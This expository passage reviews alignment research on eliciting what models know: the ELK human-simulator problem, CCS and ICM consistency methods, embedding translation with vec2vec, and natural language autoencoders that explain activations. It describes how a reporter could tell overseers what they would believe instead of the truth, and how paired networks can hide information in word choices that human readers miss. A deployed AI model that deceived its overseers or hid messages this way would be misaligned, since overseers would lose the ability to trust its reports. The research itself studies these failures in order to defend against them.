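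If they think the wolf note is 1,000 times more plausible than the snow note, it starts with a lead of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which is enough if both notes predict the labels equally well. But suppose the snow note gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 photographs, and the wolf note gives it 0.90. The snow note then gains 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.90) ≈ 9.5, which is more than the wolf note's lead. Over a large archive, even a slight predictive advantage will outweigh a moderate prior. A helper that reveals the next word has such an advantage, so the prior would have to rule it out almost completely.

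Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to label a random sample of D\*, and a network learns to imitate those labels for the rest. Generalising from snow to grass therefore depends on a person's understanding of "husky" rather than on what the network happened to learn. Christiano conceded in the comments that this ensures only good average behaviour, since a network could still fail in cases too rare to appear in the sample.

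Useful notes may also be too long to read. Christiano suggested treating them as a library. Two models would debate what to predict if everything in the library were true, and quote short passages to the judge. If the library were too long even to store, another model could generate any word of it on request. This again relies on debate, but the debaters can cite an explicit statement of what "qapla" means instead of weak evidence from hundreds of passages.

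He later became less hopeful. In the comments he said that the notes might have to closely resemble the weights of a neural network, and that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem. He told Filan that the approach would generally fail if the notes had to be text. A network might simulate the world with a billion numbers. Searching for a text that contains those numbers is much harder than training the network, and someone with the text might know where the atoms are without being able to tell where the people are.

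Barnes makes the same point with the example of a blind person who labels photographs from written instructions and would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel. She suggested making Z a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But a note that calls a snow detector a husky detector would fit the training photographs just as well as a correct one. People could reject that note only if they could see that the detector responds to snow and not to ears, tail or fur.

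### What the model knows and what people would believe

Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training a reporter directly on the predictor's internal state. They wanted a direct translator, but correct training answers can't distinguish it from a human simulator, which gives whatever answer people watching the footage would believe. Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people wrongly label 200 of 10,000 scenes, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator misses 200.

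One proposal for distinguishing an honest reporter from one that copies the observers was to have a skilled person operate the vault and try to fool the observers, then label the scene with what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred possible weaknesses in the camera, observers may not think to check for it, and a reporter that copies them will be penalised for a wrong answer. But a reporter could instead simulate a very careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

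AI assistants might teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues replied that networks may acquire some knowledge far more easily than anyone can by doing science, even with help. Christiano would look for the new knowledge directly by searching for background notes, but the most predictive notes might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". Notes on Klingon might help predict the next word very well without mentioning anything an English speaker would recognise.

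They also considered changing the training objective so that it favours a direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report.

| Change to the objective | Why it might help | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
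| Penalise computation | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning may be cheap to copy by comparison |
| Penalise use of the predictor's later results | A simulator needs to know the finished footage | It may become clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A direct translator should fit only one predictor | A simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
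| Penalise inconsistent answers about different scenes | A simulator treats each scene separately | It can learn to give answers that look consistent |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Human beliefs depend only on the footage | A simulator can use the state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the footage |

For the third row, Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether they will be right. An objective that rewards early answers therefore encourages the reporter to say "safe" at that point.

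These counterexamples show that each change could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of one way it might fail. They called their own argument against the consistency check "very far from watertight", and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method of this kind exists. According to Filan's interview, he next wanted the objective to depend on why answers are consistent, favouring consistency that has a simple cause inside the network over consistency that a reporter has contrived.

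### Practising on languages people can check

Developers could also leave Klingon out of training. They would collect translations and explanations from French, Japanese and other languages, have bilingual speakers rate them, and train one model on the ratings. They would then ask the model about Klingon and hope that it translates faithfully there too.

This feedback is better than ratings from people who can't read the source, because the French raters would penalise a fluent fabrication. But good French raters would reward a model that writes whatever raters accept as highly as one that expresses what the sentence means. These two models translate Klingon differently, because the available Klingon raters accept anything plausible.

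*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) measures a related kind of transfer on benchmark questions. It divides the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. It estimates difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard a question is from who gets it right, using language models in place of students. It then trains models on questions from one level and tests them on the others. Across several model families and sizes, training helped significantly less as the gap in difficulty grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

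The result counts against assuming that good behaviour on easy cases will extend to much harder ones. It doesn't settle the Klingon case, because it concerns questions that models find hard, and a model might understand Klingon as well as French even if raters can't mark its answers. In an experiment closer to the proposal, developers would train a model on some languages and test it on another, keeping that language's bilingual speakers out of training, as in Christiano's French experiment.

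### Training on the model's own consistent answers

The remaining proposal uses no human ratings. If a model has a single representation of what is true, its answers to many questions should be consistent, so developers might recover that representation by searching for consistent answers.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). A small program called a probe reads a model's activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training reduces

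(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which statement is true, so a probe that always labels the true statement false has the same loss as one that is always right.

As Wen and colleagues recount, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods often fail to find knowledge because many other prominent features are just as consistent. One such feature is what a typical reader would believe. If a reader gives a statement a 90% chance of being true and its negation 10%, the probabilities add up to 1 even if the reader is wrong. This kind of consistency check therefore can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

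Wen and colleagues designed a stronger test, which they call internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It assigns a label yᵢ to every example xᵢ in a set, and scores the whole set D:

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the probability that a pretrained language model gives to a label after seeing the others. It is high when all the labels seem to follow one idea that the model recognises. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between P and I(D).

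Suppose someone used ICM to judge Klingon translations. Four claims might say that A is more faithful than B, B than A, C than D, and D than C. In a sensible labelling, two are true and two are false. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.90, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.90 ≈ −21. Calling all four claims true makes the labels easier to predict, perhaps with a probability of 0.95 each. The formula subtracts 4 for the two contradictions, because it counts each one twice, once in each order. This degenerate labelling still scores higher, at 50 × 4 × ln 0.95 − 4 ≈ −14.

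Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. It usually starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and resolves any contradiction in whichever way scores best. It keeps any change that raises U. It keeps a change that lowers U with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U and T falls as the search goes on. For Δ = −5, that probability is 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early makes it easier to escape from a poor set of labels.

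The developers then train the model on the labels it produced. The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples. Wen and colleagues used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. For CCS, they reported results from the best layer of the network and the more accurate of the two possible directions.

| Task | Training on correct labels | Training on crowd workers' labels | ICM | CCS |
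|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | – | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | – | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | – | 79.7 | – |

Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments with files that contained no labels, and one of them replicated the findings separately with another model and different code. They also found that random labels with the same accuracy as ICM's gave much worse results. So something besides accuracy made ICM's labels useful, possibly that they matched the model's existing concept of the task.

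In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used the labelled pairs to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model scored this assistant, on average, as highly as one trained with human labels. The ICM-based assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

The blog task is the only one of the four that tested knowledge the human raters clearly lacked. ICM was right about 80% of the time, while people were right about 60% of the time. Still, the bloggers had stated their own gender, so correct answers existed and a person could have learned the task from them. No experiment of this kind can use facts that no human knows, because nobody could score the result. The model had also presumably read a lot of text by people whose gender was clear, whereas the Klingon model has never seen a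 translation from Klingon.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but did not tell the model this rule. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. If "a faithful translation from Klingon" is not a distinct idea in the model, ICM will fail in the same way, or it will find a more familiar idea that fits the labels, such as "the better English sentence".

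*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests this danger more broadly. Its datasets contain prominent features unrelated to truth, unequal numbers of true and false answers, or questions with no correct answer. The prompting and probing methods all did worse when a prominent feature competed with truth, and some also did worse when the numbers of true and false answers were unequal. They were often overconfident on questions of value. Combining several predictors helped with some of the competing features but didn't solve the problem.

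A set of Klingon translations could easily have all three faults. Fluency is a prominent feature, most candidate translations may be wrong, and some words may have no English equivalent. The study's warning that failures could happen "silently" applies here because there would be no correct translations to check whether the model had learned the wrong idea.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and relates debate, ICM and a method called bootstrapping to the search for coherent behaviour. A more coherent set of answers has a shorter description when the pretrained model serves as the prior. According to the theory, the pretrained model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

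Christiano wanted the prior to come from people, so that an explanation would have to make sense to them. ICM takes it from the model, which avoids the human errors that limit the raters in the blog task. But the argument for the model's prior is that it approximates the process that produced the data, and the Klingon and English archives contain no examples of translation between the two. The prior could predict either language very well and still give little reason to prefer "great success" to "minor success".

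## How are a model's internal states translated into words without labels?

Researchers have trained translators for activation vectors, even though no person could write or check the translations. Some translators map one model's vectors onto another's, much as the unsupervised dictionaries mapped German word vectors onto English ones. Others turn activations into English.

### From one model's vectors to another's

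An embedding model turns a whole passage of text into one vector, called an embedding, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually assign unrelated numbers to the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who has a database of embeddings but neither the documents nor the model that produced them. This person has another embedding model and knows that the documents are in English. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to convert the unknown model's vectors into the known model's.

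Each model has an input adapter A, a small network that moves its vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter B that moves them back out. Between the adapters sits a network T that both models use. For a vector x from model 1, the translation into model 2's space and the reconstruction in its own space are:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x)))

F₂ and R₂ do the same for vectors from model 2. Training combines four losses.

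| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Translated vectors that a discriminator can tell from real ones, and vectors in the shared space that reveal which model they came from |
| Reconstruction | The distance between x and R₁(x) |
| Cycle consistency | The distance between x and F₂(F₁(x)), its translation there and back |
| Vector space preservation | Similarities between translated vectors that don't fit those in the target space |

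Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. To test a translation, they checked whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real target vectors came from the same passage. They call the share of correct matches top-1 accuracy. For comparison, they gave the real target vectors, in shuffled order, to an optimal-transport program that searched for the best overall matching. The program's task is easier because vec2vec has no access to the candidates.

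| From → to | vec2vec: cosine | vec2vec: top-1 | Optimal transport: cosine | Optimal transport: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.83 | 0% |
| E5 → GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Stella → GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |

Cosine similarity is a poor guide here. In the GTR → E5 row, both methods score 0.83, but one finds the right passage 84% of the time and the other almost never does. All the vectors of one model tend to share a large common component, so even the wrong vector can point in nearly the right direction. The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence that the method works, because Stella and GTE were both built from BERT and Stella's vectors already match GTE's perfectly without any translation. The rows that pair models built from different networks are a better test.

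vec2vec weakens when the texts change. On medical records, its top-1 accuracy between models of different descent ranged from 1% to 60%. It also struggled with CLIP, a model trained partly on images, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models, accuracy on one pair fell to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. Training was unstable too, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run. When they removed the cycle-consistency loss, the similarity loss or the discriminators in the shared space, accuracy on the same pair fell from 91% to 0%.

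### A simpler map

A single matrix can do much the same job. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and measures the similarity S between every two cluster centres. The program then looks for the matching π between the two sets of clusters that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

Suppose model A has clusters 1, 2 and 3, with similarities of 0.8 between 1 and 2, 0.4 between 2 and 3, and 0.1 between 1 and 3. Model B has clusters p, q and r, with similarities of 0.8 between p and r, 0.4 between p and q, and 0.1 between q and r. Matching 1–r, 2–p and 3–q pairs each similarity in A with an equal one in B and scores 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.81, counting each pair of clusters once. Matching 1–p, 2–r and 3–q does this only for the largest similarity and scores 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.72.

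The program describes every vector by its similarity to each matched cluster, which makes vectors from the two models comparable. A single clustering is unreliable, so the program combines 30 of them before computing a rotation. It pairs each vector from model A with the average of its 50 closest counterparts in model B, and solves the Procrustes problem to find the best rotation. It then repeats the pairing with the rotated vectors, as Conneau and colleagues did with their dictionary.

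With about 26,000 passages per model, top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% for all 20 combinations of models. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. For GTR and GTE, the program often settled on a worse solution, with an accuracy of about 90%, until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Someone without correct pairs to measure accuracy would need another way to notice such a failure.

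### Do models share one geometry?

Jha and colleagues took their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged the evidence for the original hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that deeper or wider networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled which item in one model corresponds to which in the other, removing any real correspondence, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Larger models were still more similar in which items were each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

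Shared architecture may explain some of the remaining similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with untrained copies, whose parameters are random, using a common measure of similarity called centred kernel alignment (CKA). The untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike.

The dispute isn't settled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that lost their trend differ from those that kept it in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at nearby or distant items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend when applied to the highest similarity found across many layers, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

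The vec2vec map between GTR and Granite works whether or not models in general converge. Convergence matters more for what people infer from vec2vec. The models in the table have between 109 and 278 million parameters, and their developers trained them all to embed text, so vec2vec's success with them doesn't show that the middle layers of two large chat models would match as well.

We could match two vectors perfectly and still not know what either one means. Jha and colleagues could extract topics from translated embeddings of tweets because people can give the known model English text and see which vector it produces. They encoded the names of 19 topics with that model and chose the one closest to each translated embedding, which was correct between 24% and 38% of the time. For an activation, the same approach would find a text that puts a model into a similar state, but it would not show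 what the model has inferred from that text.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence needs a further criterion to determine what a representation is about. In Barnes's example of huskies on snow, two models might both contain a vector that appears whenever a husky is on snow. A program could match these vectors perfectly without showing whether they represent the dog or the snow.

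### Putting English in the middle

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a smaller code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made the code an English text. Their NLA, developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers take its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
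2. A modified copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. In place of one word in the prompt, it gets h. It writes an explanation z, which consists of four or five short passages and has fewer than 500 word fragments.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z without seeing h or the original text, and a learned linear map turns its internal state at the last word into a guess, AR(z).

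Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The text z is a bottleneck because any information about h that the reconstructor can't infer from z is lost. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", the explanation at the line break mentions a rabbit, and the model then uses "rabbit" as the rhyme.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as correct answers. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is a series of separate words and there is no way to move a word slightly towards a better one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward of

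r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Suppose four explanations leave errors of 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30. Their average reward is −0.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. GRPO, the algorithm used for the open models, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the last explanation more likely and the first less likely. Each score applies to a whole explanation, so a sentence in the best explanation becomes more likely even if it did nothing to reduce the error.

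The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.60 and the NLA leaves 0.18, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs typically began reinforcement learning with an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 and ended with 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

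Anthropic's less technical account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly, just as a car's number plate picks out one car without describing it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that training never requires an explanation to rule out a rival account of the same activation.

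### Do the explanations become more informative?

Since FVE compares only vectors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked what a reader could learn from the explanations. They built five evaluations around information they could expect an activation to contain. One tests for traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation implies. In another, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each, and the explanation should reveal whether the marked options are right or wrong. A third tests for whether an assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern, and a fourth is a general classification test.

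Scores improved during training for all three Claude models tested, but some gains were small. On the classification test, the explanations for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so the verbalizer must have been fairly informative before reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the remaining information may be missing from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also expect that a language model could do well on all five evaluations by reading the original text, so the evaluations can show whether an NLA is improving, but not whether its explanations contain anything that isn't in the text.

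Explanations can become less informative even as reconstruction improves. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying when a book was written or which technique the model was using on a maths problem. One possible reason is that such facts do little to narrow down the activation, so a verbalizer with limited space may drop them for details that help the reconstructor more.

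Reading a single layer also limits what an NLA can find. The same study included six models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. The verbalizer was trained on activations from layer 24, but it named the secret words more reliably when given activations from earlier layers. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 together also recovered the words more reliably than the original did from layer 24.

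Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on activations that no text had produced, which they made by combining activations into analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. Since there was no original text to reconstruct, this is some evidence that the verbalizer responds to the vector's content and doesn't only reconstruct a plausible text. Their experiments covered four models from three families.

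### Where the English comes from

Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the verbalizer to write English, so it could use a private code as long as the reconstructor learned to decode it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while FVE went up.

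The researchers solved this by training the NLA on examples before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stopped at a random point and listed the four or five features that would be most important to a language model's prediction of what comes next. For a passage about Korean history that ended with "Annals of the Jos", Opus 4.5 noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed and that the passage was a formal chronicle. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write this list from the target model's activation at the point where the passage stopped, and trained the reconstructor to recover the activation from the list.

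These examples are a kind of parallel data that pairs activations with English. But Opus 4.5 never sees the activation. It guesses from the passage what a model might be thinking, and nobody knows how often it is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces biases they did not study carefully. Throughout training, the explanations keep the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings.

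A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from this starting point. Let p be the probability of an explanation under the current verbalizer, and p₀ its probability under the verbalizer that had learned only from the summaries. In outline, reinforcement learning then maximises

E [ r − β log(p / p₀) ]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(p / p₀) is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the verbalizer starts to use a string of symbols a hundred times more often than it did at first, that string costs it β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. It pays to use the string only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

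The method is unsupervised in that nobody supplies correct explanations of activations, but it does not learn how to express them in English from the activations alone. The target model could already write English, Opus 4.5 provided example summaries to show what an explanation looks like, and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to those examples. The reconstruction loss then selects, from texts of roughly this kind, the ones that best identify the activation. If the summaries describe a model's internal states in misleading terms, the loss does little to discourage those terms as long as they identify the activation.

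The rise in FVE shows that reinforcement learning adds something beyond training on the summaries. To find out whether it teaches a more general skill, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from four stages of training and trained each one further to answer questions about activations. All of them did better than Opus 4.6 trained on the questions alone. But the verbalizer trained only on the summaries sometimes beat those that had also had reinforcement learning. A simpler approach, training a model to reproduce the words just before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute.

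### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. Its developers train it with supervision, on cases where they know the answer because they controlled the text. For example, they might instruct an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, take an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about what the assistant will discuss. They then ask the oracle about other activations and hope the skill generalizes.

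According to Anthropic's *activation oracles*, such models can to some extent uncover secret knowledge that developers had trained into another model, including a word that the model hints at but never states. Researchers can also ask an oracle directly about what interests them, whereas an NLA may not mention it.

The question can mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted scores by as much as 10%, and that their oracles confidently invented answers. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. An NLA receives no such hint, so the researchers give more weight to an explanation that mentions Russian unprompted. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong. In many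 apparent successes, the oracle had recovered nearby text from the activation and paraphrased it, rather than reading anything deeper.

Chalnev independently developed a method close to NLAs, *cycle consistent activation oracles*, which combines the two kinds of training. A model is first trained on about 50,000 examples of answering questions and predicting nearby words. It then learns to describe activations of Qwen3-8B well enough for an encoder to rebuild them. A penalty again keeps the text readable, but this one compares it with the original Qwen model's output.

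The descriptions identified 95.7% of 1,000 activations, meaning that the vector rebuilt from the description was closer to the original than to any other. But Chalnev found that most descriptions were guesses about the surrounding text. For example, where a word problem has Alice giving apples to Bob, one description has Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with probes trained on labelled activations. A separate language model answered each question by reading the description.

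| Question | Probe on the activation | Reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in the biography male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which of two languages is the text in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The score for language was no better than chance, but it rose to 78.5% when the training text included other languages. The descriptions also often left out the results of arithmetic. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time, but the description contained it only 52% of the time.

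## How can a translator pass its own test and still say false things?

Unsupervised translators and NLAs both learn from a round trip, in which one network writes a text and another recovers the original from it. Suppose Klingon has one word, *qapla*, for "great success" and another, *qapmach* (invented for this example), for "minor success". The table compares a correct pair of networks with a pair that swaps the two meanings.

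| Klingon original | Correct pair: English | Correct pair: back to Klingon | Swapped pair: English | Swapped pair: back to Klingon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *qapla* | great success | *qapla* | minor success | *qapla* |
| *qapmach* | minor success | *qapmach* | great success | *qapmach* |

Both pairs recover every original, so both get a perfect score. The swapped pair gets every translation wrong, but its second network undoes the first network's mistake.

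The same thing works for any consistent mistake. Let f be a correct translator into English and g a correct translator back, so that g(f(x)) = x. Let s be any one-to-one relabelling of English words. A pair that applies s on the way out and reverses it on the way back gives

g(s⁻¹(s(f(x)))) = g(f(x)) = x

The relabelling cancels out when the text is translated back, so it doesn't change the round-trip score. If Klingon had five words for degrees of success, there would be 5! = 120 ways to match them one-to-one with five English expressions. All 120 would score perfectly, but only one would translate every word correctly. Checking whether the English is plausible could rule out some of the wrong ones, but not swaps like the one between salmon and herring, which leave the English just as plausible.

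### Ways to score well without translating

Consistent relabelling is one of several degenerate solutions. The table shows how five of them might translate a Klingon sentence that means "The captain had a great success at the river".

| Degenerate solution | Possible output | Why the round trip still works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent relabelling | The captain had a minor success at the river. | The second network turns "minor" back into "great". |
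| Hidden information | The weather is rather fine today. | The two networks have a private convention in which "rather fine" stands for this sentence. |
| Copying | The Klingon sentence, unchanged | There is nothing to undo. |
| Gist only | An officer did well somewhere. | The second network guesses the details and earns partial credit. |
| Fluent invention | The captain had a great success at the river on his birthday. | The second network ignores the birthday. |

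A network can hide information in a few word choices. If it can choose between two synonyms at 20 places in a text, it can send 20 bits, enough to single out one of about a million originals, without changing what the text means to a human reader. An early example comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method that learns to convert between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. Part of its loss measures how well it recovers the original picture. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found that its networks hid details of the photograph in the map, as a pattern too faint for people to notice, so the return network could restore details that the map did not visibly show. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* traces the problem of hidden information in reconstruction training back to this result.

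Copying is a risk wherever the output can contain the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations sometimes quote sentences from the source text word for word. The explanations can't include the whole text because they have to be shorter than the training texts. A quotation is true, but it shows only what the model read, and people use an NLA to learn how the model interpreted it.

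A translation often conveys the gist of its source but includes invented details. In one well-documented kind of fabrication, a machine translation system keeps the type of a detail but changes the detail itself. Unsupervised systems did this when they turned *octobre* ("October") into "May" and *vier* ("four") into "eight". Their output reads naturally because it still has a month or a number where the source has one. NLAs make similar mistakes.

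### How often explanations of activations are false

An NLA's explanation includes claims about the text the target model was reading, which anyone with the text can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract and judge these claims. They found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records falsely described it as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that fits the subject.

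The example summaries and the penalty that keep explanations from becoming garbled don't stop the translator from saying false things, because a false sentence about a Korean chronicle is as readable as a true one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three open models and scored three qualities of the explanations separately. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged all three qualities but received different material for each.

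| Quality | What the judge reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation and a question | The answer, for example what the text is about or how it continues |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | Whether the text states or implies each claim |
| Writing | The explanation alone | How many passages are unclear, contradictory or repetitive |

One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The explanation is of some use, because a reader would correctly gather that the text reveals somebody's real name. But the names are all wrong, which counts against source support, and they contradict each other, which counts as a writing defect. The explanation seems to have kept the double letters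 at the end of "Grizzell" but not the name.

Lek and colleagues also scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In the table, "properties" is the judge's accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the source text, such as its topic or tense. "Continuation" is its accuracy at picking the true next passage from ten candidates, where random guessing would score 10%. Unsupported claims include claims that the text contradicts.

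| Target model | Properties (%) | Continuation (%) | Unsupported claims (%) | Share of the explanation they take up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

So a reader can nearly always use an explanation to tell how the text continues, even when at least three quarters of the explanation's checkable claims have no support in the text. But the source-support judge compares the claims with the text, not with the activation, so if the target model had misread Jonn Hart's name, an accurate report of its mistake would count as unsupported. The judge also skips predictions about upcoming text and claims about the model's hidden computation, so the table doesn't show how often an NLA is wrong about those.

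In the reruns, explanations became both more useful and less reliable. Lek and colleagues tested usefulness with pairs of similar texts that call for opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Asked who lent the book, the judge does no better than chance without an explanation. At the start of reinforcement learning, the right explanation raised the probability it gave to the correct answer from 50% to between 60% and 67%, depending on the target model. Later in training, the figure was between 68% and 82%. (These are geometric means, worked out from the published log-probabilities.)

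Meanwhile, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, the third model. Many things change together over a training run, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims. Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two have to go together. It is also unclear why they found a rise when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a flat rate. The two studies used different target models, texts and judges.

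### Rewarding more than the average activation

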